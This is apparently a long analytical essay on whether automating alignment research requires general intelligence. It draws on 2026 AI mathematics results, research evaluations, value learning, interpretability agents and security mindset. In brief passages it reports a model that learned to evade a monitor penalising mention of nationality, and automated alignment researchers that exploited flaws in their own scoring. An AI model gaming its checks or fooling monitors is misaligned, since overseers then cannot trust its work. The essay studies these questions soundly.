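If alignment mainly needs labour, the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is small but above zero. If p is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and above 99% after 50,000. If alignment needs an insight that only minds above some threshold can have, p is zero for every weaker system, and no number of attempts will help. Developers would then see a lot of research but no solution until a more capable model arrived.

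Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of bad ideas, ten thousand attempts will produce about a hundred approved bad ideas and perhaps one good one. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about alignment research by humans, writing that people in the field cannot tell real progress from the rest and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. So even if the labour model is right, plentiful labour has limited use without a reliable check.

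### AI in mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians can check proofs unusually well with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see what AI labour can achieve when errors in review are not the obstacle.

One of the year's results was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, which came from work with Anthropic's model Fable by July 2026. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps from a space to itself. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find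 it. The search evidently involved some skill, but the problem was decades old and completely precise.

The records for elliptic curves fit the labour model better. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the others. In *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, Bischoff reported in September that Claude, Anthropic's AI, had taken days to beat a record that had taken people years of searching to set. By 17 October, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. The record had been 29 in August. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traced the AI-assisted searches to a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

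OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took far more work. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents did the remaining work after people had supplied the central idea.

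The Riemann hypothesis is a more demanding test. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function, which control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on a single line. A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, says only that these zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip that contains them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas.

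Mathematicians had long expected that proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, would take new concepts. OpenAI's proof, published in October, introduced none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof instead made new connections between existing ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

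This result should lower confidence in the first step of the argument about alignment. Number theorists understand their subject much better than anyone understands alignment, and they were still wrong about whether this problem needed a new concept. People who sense that alignment needs a new concept could also be wrong.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two quite different methods that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the analogous setting for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

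Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. An older proof, for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, uses multiplicity, the fact that a function can vanish more than once at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, which is √X links for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand links when X is a million. He expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

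People disagree about how much the proof depended on Alpöge. Quanta Magazine's weekly column, *Transformation*, judged that this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seemed to have required Alpöge's expertise. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the magazine contrasted his months of work with Claude with OpenAI's 377 results from October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. That goes beyond the evidence, because a success with a guide does not show what would have happened without one. But by Alpöge's own account, a person chose the direction.

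It is also unclear whether the proof contains new concepts. Alpöge describes one of the two starting ideas as new and shocking, but Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which sounds more like another synthesis. The original proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams writes that it is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

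Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, responded that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI development itself. This fits his warning in *AGI Ruin* that people who excel in fields with fast, clear feedback may not do equally great work elsewhere. The models may have the same limitation.

### Choosing experiments and finishing projects

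Most alignment research is less tidy than mathematics, and two evaluations from autumn 2026 test work that is closer to alignment research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

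Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the models of that month were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. Good judgement about what to try next is part of what people mean by insight, so this is evidence against a threshold that only people can cross, although the tasks supplied the research question.

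*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standards it applies to people. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

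In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

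The last weakness matters most for a plan that relies on many attempts. If models cannot recognise work better than their own, they make poor reviewers, and someone else has to find the one good idea in ten thousand. Relying on first attempts is probably easier to fix, because developers can make a model try again. Epoch is a single organisation with its own idea of good work. Its results may also become outdated quickly, because its best score rose by 17 points between October and November.

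### Deciding what to prove

Claude and Alpöge had a fixed goal, a statement that Riemann had written down 167 years earlier. In an Anthropic paper on the same problem that lists Claude as the author, Claude produced and verified the argument, but a person, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation. Inventing a concept to reach a fixed goal is different from deciding which goal captures the problem, and alignment researchers still disagree about the goal.

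Even a proof in Lean depends on a judgement of this kind. Torres lists four questions to ask of any such proof, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted shortly before Alpöge's announcement. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Computers can do most of the work of answering the last three. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) addresses the first by presenting the five theorems as they appear in Lean and explaining why they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

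That was manageable because the hypothesis is short and everyone agrees on what it says. But a flawless Lean proof that an AI will never cause harm would be only as good as its formal definition of "harm", and Lean cannot check whether that definition is right.

Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that picks the wrong target. It trains AIs in video games and simulations, where they pursue goals that the operators state in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Soares predicts that the good behaviour will collapse once a system becomes general enough to work well far outside its training, because its alignment will not carry over with its abilities. An automated researcher that raised all of OpenMind's scores would still not have solved this problem.

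Soares prefers a target that Yudkowsky proposed: getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells would take great ability. Making strawberries rather than something else would show that people can direct the AI, and stopping afterwards would show that it accepts limits. But this is a good target only if abilities leap ahead of alignment as Soares expects, and the commenter who compared alignment to building cars expects no such leap. Soares concedes that people who doubt his view now are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. So choosing between these targets is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

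There is little direct evidence about how well models do conceptual work. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that frontier models already seemed decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and that he found them helpful in thinking through conceptual questions. This is one philosopher's impression of models that are now old. A formal test would need an answer key, and experts can't agree on one for conceptual questions.

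Researchers could get around this by training a model only on text from before some idea appeared and seeing whether it arrives at the idea. For example, they could exclude everything written since 2018 and ask the model how training might produce a deceptive AI. This would test whether a model can invent concepts that later proved useful, but it would be a weaker test of whether the model can tell, at the time, which of its ideas are useful.

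People could also choose the targets themselves and leave the rest to machines, much as Alpöge chose a direction and Claude did much of the work. The machines would then need less breadth, but the plan would depend on human judgement about targets, and Carlsmith points out that people have a weak record of settling disagreements in that area.

None of the successes of 2026 shows that a narrow system would be enough. Claude and OpenAI's models are general language models trained on far more than mathematics, and nobody knows how much of that breadth the proofs required. But the results count against the idea that deep insight comes only with all-round competence. Anthropic's models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that its best public model fell short of Epoch's standard for ordinary office work. As with the earlier AI-complete problems, a specialised program's success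 would challenge the exclusion claim more directly. The 2017 search that produced Swish is only a small precedent, because people had told the program what to look for.

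## Whether alignment needs a model of human and machine minds

Making an AI do what people intend requires working out what they intend, and checking that it will keep doing so also requires working out what the AI is aiming at. Both tasks look like psychology, which touches almost everything people care about, so modelling minds is the second ability that people say makes alignment general.

### How complicated human values are

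In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that has to act well without any further information about people once its designers have finished it. He argues that its goals would have to contain a great deal of information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Yudkowsky holds that no short program captures what people value.

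His main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Reducing the others to happiness could mean losing them. A little more freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful system whose only goal was happiness would have no reason to provide freedom if it could fill the world with brains set to maximum pleasure.

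Adding exceptions takes a long time. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, designers ask an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When they object, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. Each objection adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky also thinks values are fragile, so an AI with 95% of the full description might produce none of the value, for example if the description left out only that somebody has to be conscious to live a good life.

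Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake is better evidence for the thesis that human values can't be reduced to a few simple rules than Yudkowsky's counting argument. He argues that there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings can't be compressed. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by even ten bytes. A string picked at random is therefore almost certain to be incompressible, but human values are not random. English text isn't random either, and ordinary software compresses it easily.

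Even if human values are as complex as the thesis claims, that does not show that alignment needs general intelligence. A telephone directory contains a lot of information, but a simple program can search it. Yudkowsky compares defining worthwhile happiness to hand-writing a rule that recognises pictures of cats. Nobody managed to write that rule, but narrow neural networks learned it from labelled pictures. The complexity of values is therefore a reason to have machines learn them. Yudkowsky also concludes this, but he warns that the examples may not settle important distinctions.

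Another of his arguments bears more directly on generality. Learning facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That is why brains that evolved to find fruit could also discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a system that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail on a fourth, and it will have to learn about values in every area where it acts. But its knowledge of values needs to be only as broad as its job. A system that schedules trains, for example, has to know what passengers want from trains.

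### Mitchell's case for a theory of intelligence

In December 2022, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that getting machines to grasp our intent requires understanding intelligence. In one of her examples, an owner rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it when its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards. Values such as truthfulness are harder to convey than "don't hit the furniture", because people also want a truthful assistant to protect their privacy and avoid insulting others. Mitchell concluded that machines would first need humanlike concepts, and she considered giving them such concepts the most important open problem in AI.

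Mitchell questioned whether people can insert goals into an intelligent system at all. She argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports many alignment researchers' assumption that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. In her view, human intelligence is closely tied to our goals, our sense of self and our culture, so she expected a generally intelligent AI to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing. She wrote that we can't even define the alignment problem without a broad scientific theory of intelligence.

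This supports the breadth claim, since such a theory would draw on several sciences. It supports the exclusion claim less, because people could develop the theory themselves and use narrow systems for parts of the work. People can also control something before they have a general theory of it, though not always safely. Engineers built useful steam engines decades before physicists worked out thermodynamics, but some of the boilers exploded.

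### Knowing what people value and acting on it

The part of Mitchell's argument about concepts looked weaker after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, because the model usually did what people meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before.

Barnett separated two problems. The first is specifying a function that rates how good an outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. The second is getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. He argued that MIRI had presented both as hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic and explained that Mickey's instructions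 had left out other things he cared about.

According to Barnett, people could soon use a language model as the function by describing an outcome and asking whether it is good. Understanding human values is not enough for this, because an AI that understands them might still lie or stay silent. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers it gives.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences. In his view, the complexity of values matters because designers have to get all that detail into the system's preferences, which the ability to predict approval does not accomplish.

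One commenter suggested that a short piece of code could now do this by telling the AI to ask a language model what is good. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that code for dialling a random phone number and asking whoever picks up would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others found the analogy poor because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, whereas a language model built into the AI could follow its reasoning as it happens. This is a real advantage, but Bensinger is still right that the code works only if the AI treats the answers as binding and does not look for bad outcomes that the language model happens to rate highly.

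Another commenter asked how anybody knows that a language model only predicts human preferences and does not share them. The text the model produces may not settle this question. A more moderate critic of Barnett accepted that current models care about our preferences, but wrote that alignment needs powerful models to care robustly, without competing goals and in a way that does not break down when they optimise much harder.

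Barnett and MIRI disagree mostly about what MIRI used to think. GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions reasonably well while falling far short of AGI. That is fairly clear evidence that this part of modelling human minds is not AGI-complete, though it did need broad training. Both sides agree that making a system act on such judgements is a separate problem.

### Why behaviour does not fix values

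Predicting people's behaviour, even perfectly, is also not enough to determine what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches what people do and infers the reward they are pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot infer this reward from behaviour without assuming something about how rational people are.

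Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. The policy comes from a reward function R, which scores actions, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person more would add no information.

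Suppose Ann always chooses tea over water and water over coffee. Here are two sets of rewards that she might have:

| Drink | Reward R | Reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | −1 |
| Water | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | −1 | 1 |

If Ann is rational and has reward R, she takes the drink with the higher score, so she chooses tea over coffee. If she is perfectly irrational and has reward −R, she takes the drink with the *lower* score, so she again chooses tea over coffee. The two Anns also agree about water, and would agree about any other drink added to the menu. In general, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p treats its opposite. Then

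(−p)(−R) = p(R).

A third possibility is that Ann has no preferences and picks these drinks by reflex. Someone who can predict all her choices still doesn't know whether she would be better off with tea or coffee. Even in principle, asking her does not help, because speech is also behaviour, and if she always acted against her own interests, she would still say she likes tea.

Most people would reject the irrational Ann as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, does not settle which explanation is right. The irrational explanation differs from the rational one by a couple of minus signs, so it is about equally simple. The explanation without preferences is among the simplest that fit.

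A realistic account of a person is probably more complex than either, because it has to include the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get such details right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and their other results assume a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity.

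People interpret one another all the time, so they must be adding something to what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions. One might be that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy and they aren't rushed. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest. Language models probably learn many of them from text, where people constantly explain each other's mistakes. But somebody still has to decide that a machine should interpret people as they interpret each other, because that can't be settled by observation.

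Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains a similar difficulty about learning goals. To learn a goal, a system has to correct its current version of the goal against some standard, and that standard is then its real final goal. In an example Petersen borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's fixed goal is to realise whatever values are described in an envelope. The AI can keep improving its guesses about those values, but its designers had to give it the goal of realising them.

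Better prediction is therefore not enough. An AGI that could foresee everything Ann will ever do would face the same ambiguity as a program that only recommends drinks, and both would need the same assumption. General intelligence may be insufficient for this part of alignment. It may also be unnecessary, because a narrow learner can infer a simple preference once its designers have supplied the assumption. Mitchell mentions robots that learned to do backflips from the choices of people who watched short clips of their attempts and picked the best. It is much harder to say whether a narrow learner could learn *all* human values.

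### Aiming at less than full human values

Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a smaller target. An AI that follows instructions has to understand each request and what the user would object to, but it doesn't need a complete account of what is good. Another target is corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system or switch it off. Yudkowsky told Barnett that he would rather give a superintelligence values like this than a language model's picture of human morality. He doubted that the training text contains such values, because humans don't have them, but a commenter replied that people do write about them.

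A corrigible AI could do most kinds of alignment research under supervision, including research on human values, because people could stop it and fix its mistakes. Corrigibility would not protect against mistakes that nobody notices. The AI would also have to avoid manipulating the people who correct it, which still requires some understanding of human psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward. Applying this test requires knowing that reward. A cruder rule, such as stopping whenever someone presses a certain button, requires no psychology, but it does not prevent the AI from talking people out of pressing the button.

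A more drastic approach is to keep the AI ignorant of minds. Arbital, a reference site on alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but may model minds only in a few simple, approved ways. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked when it was unfashionable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. Such an AI would find it harder to deceive its programmers and would be less likely to commit "mindcrime", which here means simulating a person in such detail that the simulation can suffer.

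The restriction is difficult to enforce. The designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human or anything that humans partly affect, which includes most of what happens on Earth. Human monitors could approve each new subject, but if the AI opened one every second, they would have 86,400 to check per day. Most of the work on corrigibility would also remain. In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano judged the idea so unlikely to become relevant that it wasn't worth thinking about until more urgent topics ran out.

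A behaviorist genie could still help with alignment by designing secure hardware or proving theorems about software. But its designers would also have restricted its understanding of AI minds, including its own, so it could not study how a model acquires its goals, which is a large part of the research people want to automate.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make a more moderate case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They accept that AI may need to model people but want more research on systems that don't, partly because people can check those systems' work more reliably. For example, if an AI that designs a city's transit system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to human inspectors probably is good. If the AI also knows what people approve of, the design may only look good.

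Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good, and all the good ones pass inspection. If 5% of the bad ones also pass, a design that passes has a 95% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what impresses inspectors and 60% of its bad designs pass, that chance falls to about 63%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares with past tests, which makes the test score a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

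They also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, a puzzle-solving AI will fail at puzzles, while an AI with a detailed model of human preferences may pursue exactly what people most want to avoid.

An AI without human models could work on several safety problems that Kumar and Garrabrant list, such as measuring side effects, building secure containment and preventing systems from exploiting loopholes in their goals. It would be much worse at turning a vague request into a precise task, and it would struggle to design things that depend on knowledge of their users, such as transit systems. Researchers would also have to give up methods that rely on human feedback, such as AI debate, at least in their usual form.

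Kumar and Garrabrant observed in 2019 that an AI trained on human text is much more likely to model humans than one trained in artificial worlds. Developers have since relied heavily on human text. Following the proposal to avoid human models would now mean building a very different kind of AI from the language models that do automated research. Such an AI would probably struggle to interpret those language models, which learned by imitating people.

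### Whether interpretability needs a theory of machine thinking

Interpretability research explains what AI systems are doing in terms that people can understand, often by examining their internal mechanisms. Some of this work is measurement, such as switching off one component of a model to see how the output changes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that safety requires more than finding out which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole sentence would not be enough either, because the system might treat it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's most relevant beliefs and goals over time. He uses "belief" and "goal" loosely enough that even a thermostat has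 the goal of reaching 70 degrees, so thought logging does not require first deciding whether machines have minds.

Chalmers connects this to an old problem in philosophy. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter also has all the physical facts about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies most directly to Davidson's version, and an interpreter who can look inside a machine is in a position closer to that of Lewis's interpreter.

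Inspecting a machine's internals does not remove every ambiguity about what it values. Suppose engineers open a robot that behaves like Ann and find a table with −1 for tea, 0 for water and 1 for coffee, along with a routine that picks the lowest number. They could read the numbers as rewards, which would make the robot perverse, or as costs, which would make it sensible. Engineers routinely write programs that minimise costs, and nobody thinks those programs irrational. Petersen argues more generally that a machine's physical state is usually not enough to determine what it values.

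This hardly matters for the robot, because both descriptions predict the same choices. It matters more when two descriptions predict different behaviour in new situations, as they can with deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring something about. An opossum that plays dead is acting on instinct, while a poker player who bluffs has a view about what the opponent will think. A detector for dangerous AI has to distinguish strategic deception from behaviour like the opossum's. To test such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label.

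Such labels are hard to get. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself to judge. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor or picked up a habit of wording. Smith and his co-authors at Google DeepMind suggest changing a model's situation to see whether its behaviour depends on what it believes about others. But this requires deciding what the model believes, which takes some theory of how it thinks as well as measurement. The theory might be fairly modest, since it only has to indicate which experiments can distinguish deliberate deception from habit. Flattery, by contrast, is easy to measure from a model's behaviour, and developers can probably train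 it away without determining the model's motives.

### AI agents that interpret models

Much interpretability work makes no claims about beliefs or goals, and AI agents can already do some of it. Researchers often study circuits, groups of components inside a model that carry out a task together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 circuits with 163 components, in small models built with known right answers. One circuit calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The agent gets the circuit and some examples, observes a component, guesses its role, and alters the component's activity to test the guess.

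Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right label from five options for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 44%. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases. The agents were weakest at testing their guesses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked.

The ranking changed when Khan and colleagues moved to a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight components correctly. Gemini got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that were only correlated with the answer for causes. In a separate comparison, the researchers let Claude choose its own procedure, and it tested causes in only 15 of 31 tasks.

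In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to repeat six analyses that human experts had published. Its explanations seemed competitive with the experts', but the model had apparently memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess parts of others. The experts' answers were not always reliable either. They had labelled one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but when Haklay and colleagues checked, it attended most strongly there in only 42% of cases.

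Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve on giving a model a fixed set of results and asking it once. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) found that repeated testing beat one-shot explanations, but for single features and neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, reports no clear gains when agents use current tools for reading a model's internals, such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity.

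These results suggest that the work can be partly divided between narrow programs and more general models. Khan and colleagues note that automated methods already locate circuits by testing which parts of a model matter, and these methods are very narrow. Explaining the circuits has so far taken broadly trained language models, though not AGIs. Newer models will probably write code that fails less often.

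Better coding alone is less likely to reveal a model's goals. The five labels in Khan's benchmark cover jobs such as detecting a letter or combining two signals, and the answers come from the programs the researchers built the models to follow. A similar test of thought logging would need models whose goals people already knew. Researchers do train models to have hidden aims for auditing agents to look for, but Smith and colleagues warn that these models' motives are about as hard to establish as any other model's.

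## Whether alignment needs reasoning about an adversary

Reasoning about an adversary is the last of the three abilities that people say make alignment require general intelligence. The argument is that training may give an AI aims its developers did not intend, and the AI may then look for flaws in whatever method they use to align it. It may also be cleverer than they are. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that people can't check every option a smarter system considers, because some of those options would never occur to them. If only an equally general mind could anticipate what such a system might find, then a narrow AI could not design a defence against it.

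### Average cases and worst cases

Engineers usually want a product to work well in the conditions it will normally meet. Let L(x) be the harm a system does when it receives input x, and let P(x) be the probability of that input. Ordinary engineering tries to keep the average small:

average harm = Σ P(x) · L(x).

Security engineers have to assume that somebody will pick the most damaging input, so they try to keep down

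worst-case harm = max L(x),

where x can be anything the attacker is able to supply.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist, Yudkowsky shows how far apart average and worst-case harm can be. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so, and even at a billion random inputs per second, nobody would see a failure before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might still find one of the bad inputs. If each misbehaviour counts as one unit of harm, the average harm is 10⁻²³⁰⁰ and the worst-case harm is 1.

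The expert in the dialogue thinks the adversary matters less than the optimisation. Anything that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into rare states, even without malice. Training that rewards a model for passing a check also favours bad work that the check misses. Some automated alignment researchers have exploited flaws in their own scoring, although nobody built them to be adversarial.

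The same expert says a defender doesn't have to be as clever as the attacker. If no input makes the program misbehave, it doesn't matter if the designer has an IQ of 140 and the attacker 160, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". This is a serious problem for the argument that only a general mind could design the defence.

### The security mindset

Yudkowsky took the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card to fill in with the address where the company should post the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

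Yudkowsky divides the mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with this skill worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. But a thief who can read the file can probably read the key too, and hiding seven keys in seven places adds little protection.

The deeper skill is to make the system's safety depend on fewer assumptions. A designer with this skill stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer can hash what a user types and compare the result with the stored hash. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody will read the password file.

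MIRI's dialogue applies this to an AI that might improve itself overnight. Yudkowsky would have the system measure its own progress and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer approves. If the measurement works, the design is safe whether that progress takes a month or a millisecond, so nobody has to guess the speed in advance.

Yudkowsky thinks the deeper skill is rare and doubts that written advice can teach it. His follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that the skill matters most for very novel systems, whose designers have no established practices to look up. An AI much more capable than people would be novel. The philanthropist in the first dialogue objects that the two skills may differ only in how clever the ideas are. If so, limited AI systems could have some of the deeper skill and gain more as they improve. If the deeper skill instead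 requires a distinct step in ability, they might lack it completely. Yudkowsky supports his view with examples and his experience of other people, which leaves the question open. Even if he is right, the skill could be rare without being general.

### Finding flaws and deciding where to look

A threat model defines what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. Cryptographers who study AES, a widely used cipher, often assume that the attacker can have any text encrypted under a fixed secret key and see the result. Once they have stated this assumption, much of the search for flaws can be mechanical. For example, a program can try one key after another without modeling the attacker.

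A formal proof can cover every attacker without modeling any of them. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each message bit with a secret key bit chosen by a fair coin toss, transmitting 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Whether the message bit is 0 or 1, the chance of transmitting a 1 is exactly 1/2, so the transmitted bit reveals nothing about the message bit, even to a superintelligent eavesdropper.

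The proof that a one-time pad is unbreakable assumes that the key is random, secret and never reused. In the 1940s, the Soviet makers of some one-time pads printed duplicate pages, which let American codebreakers read some of the encrypted messages. The proof was correct, but those pads did not meet its assumptions. A program can list a proof's formal assumptions, but seeing that a printing office might break one requires knowledge of the world.

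Noticing what a threat model omits is therefore harder to confine to one field. MIRI's dialogue quotes a case in which companies emailed customers from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the customers' replies, some of which included bank account details. The companies had assumed that replies went nowhere, a mistake unrelated to the strength of their encryption.

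For alignment, the false assumption might concern the hardware, the training data or the people in charge, which gives the breadth claim some support. But a threat model that includes everything imaginable is useless, because no system could satisfy it. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), Schneier himself warned of "a certain blindness" that comes from dwelling on worst cases. As with choosing research targets, people could judge which dangers to take seriously and leave the search to machines.

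### The attack on HAWK

An AI found a flaw in HAWK that specialists had missed in two years of review. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice.

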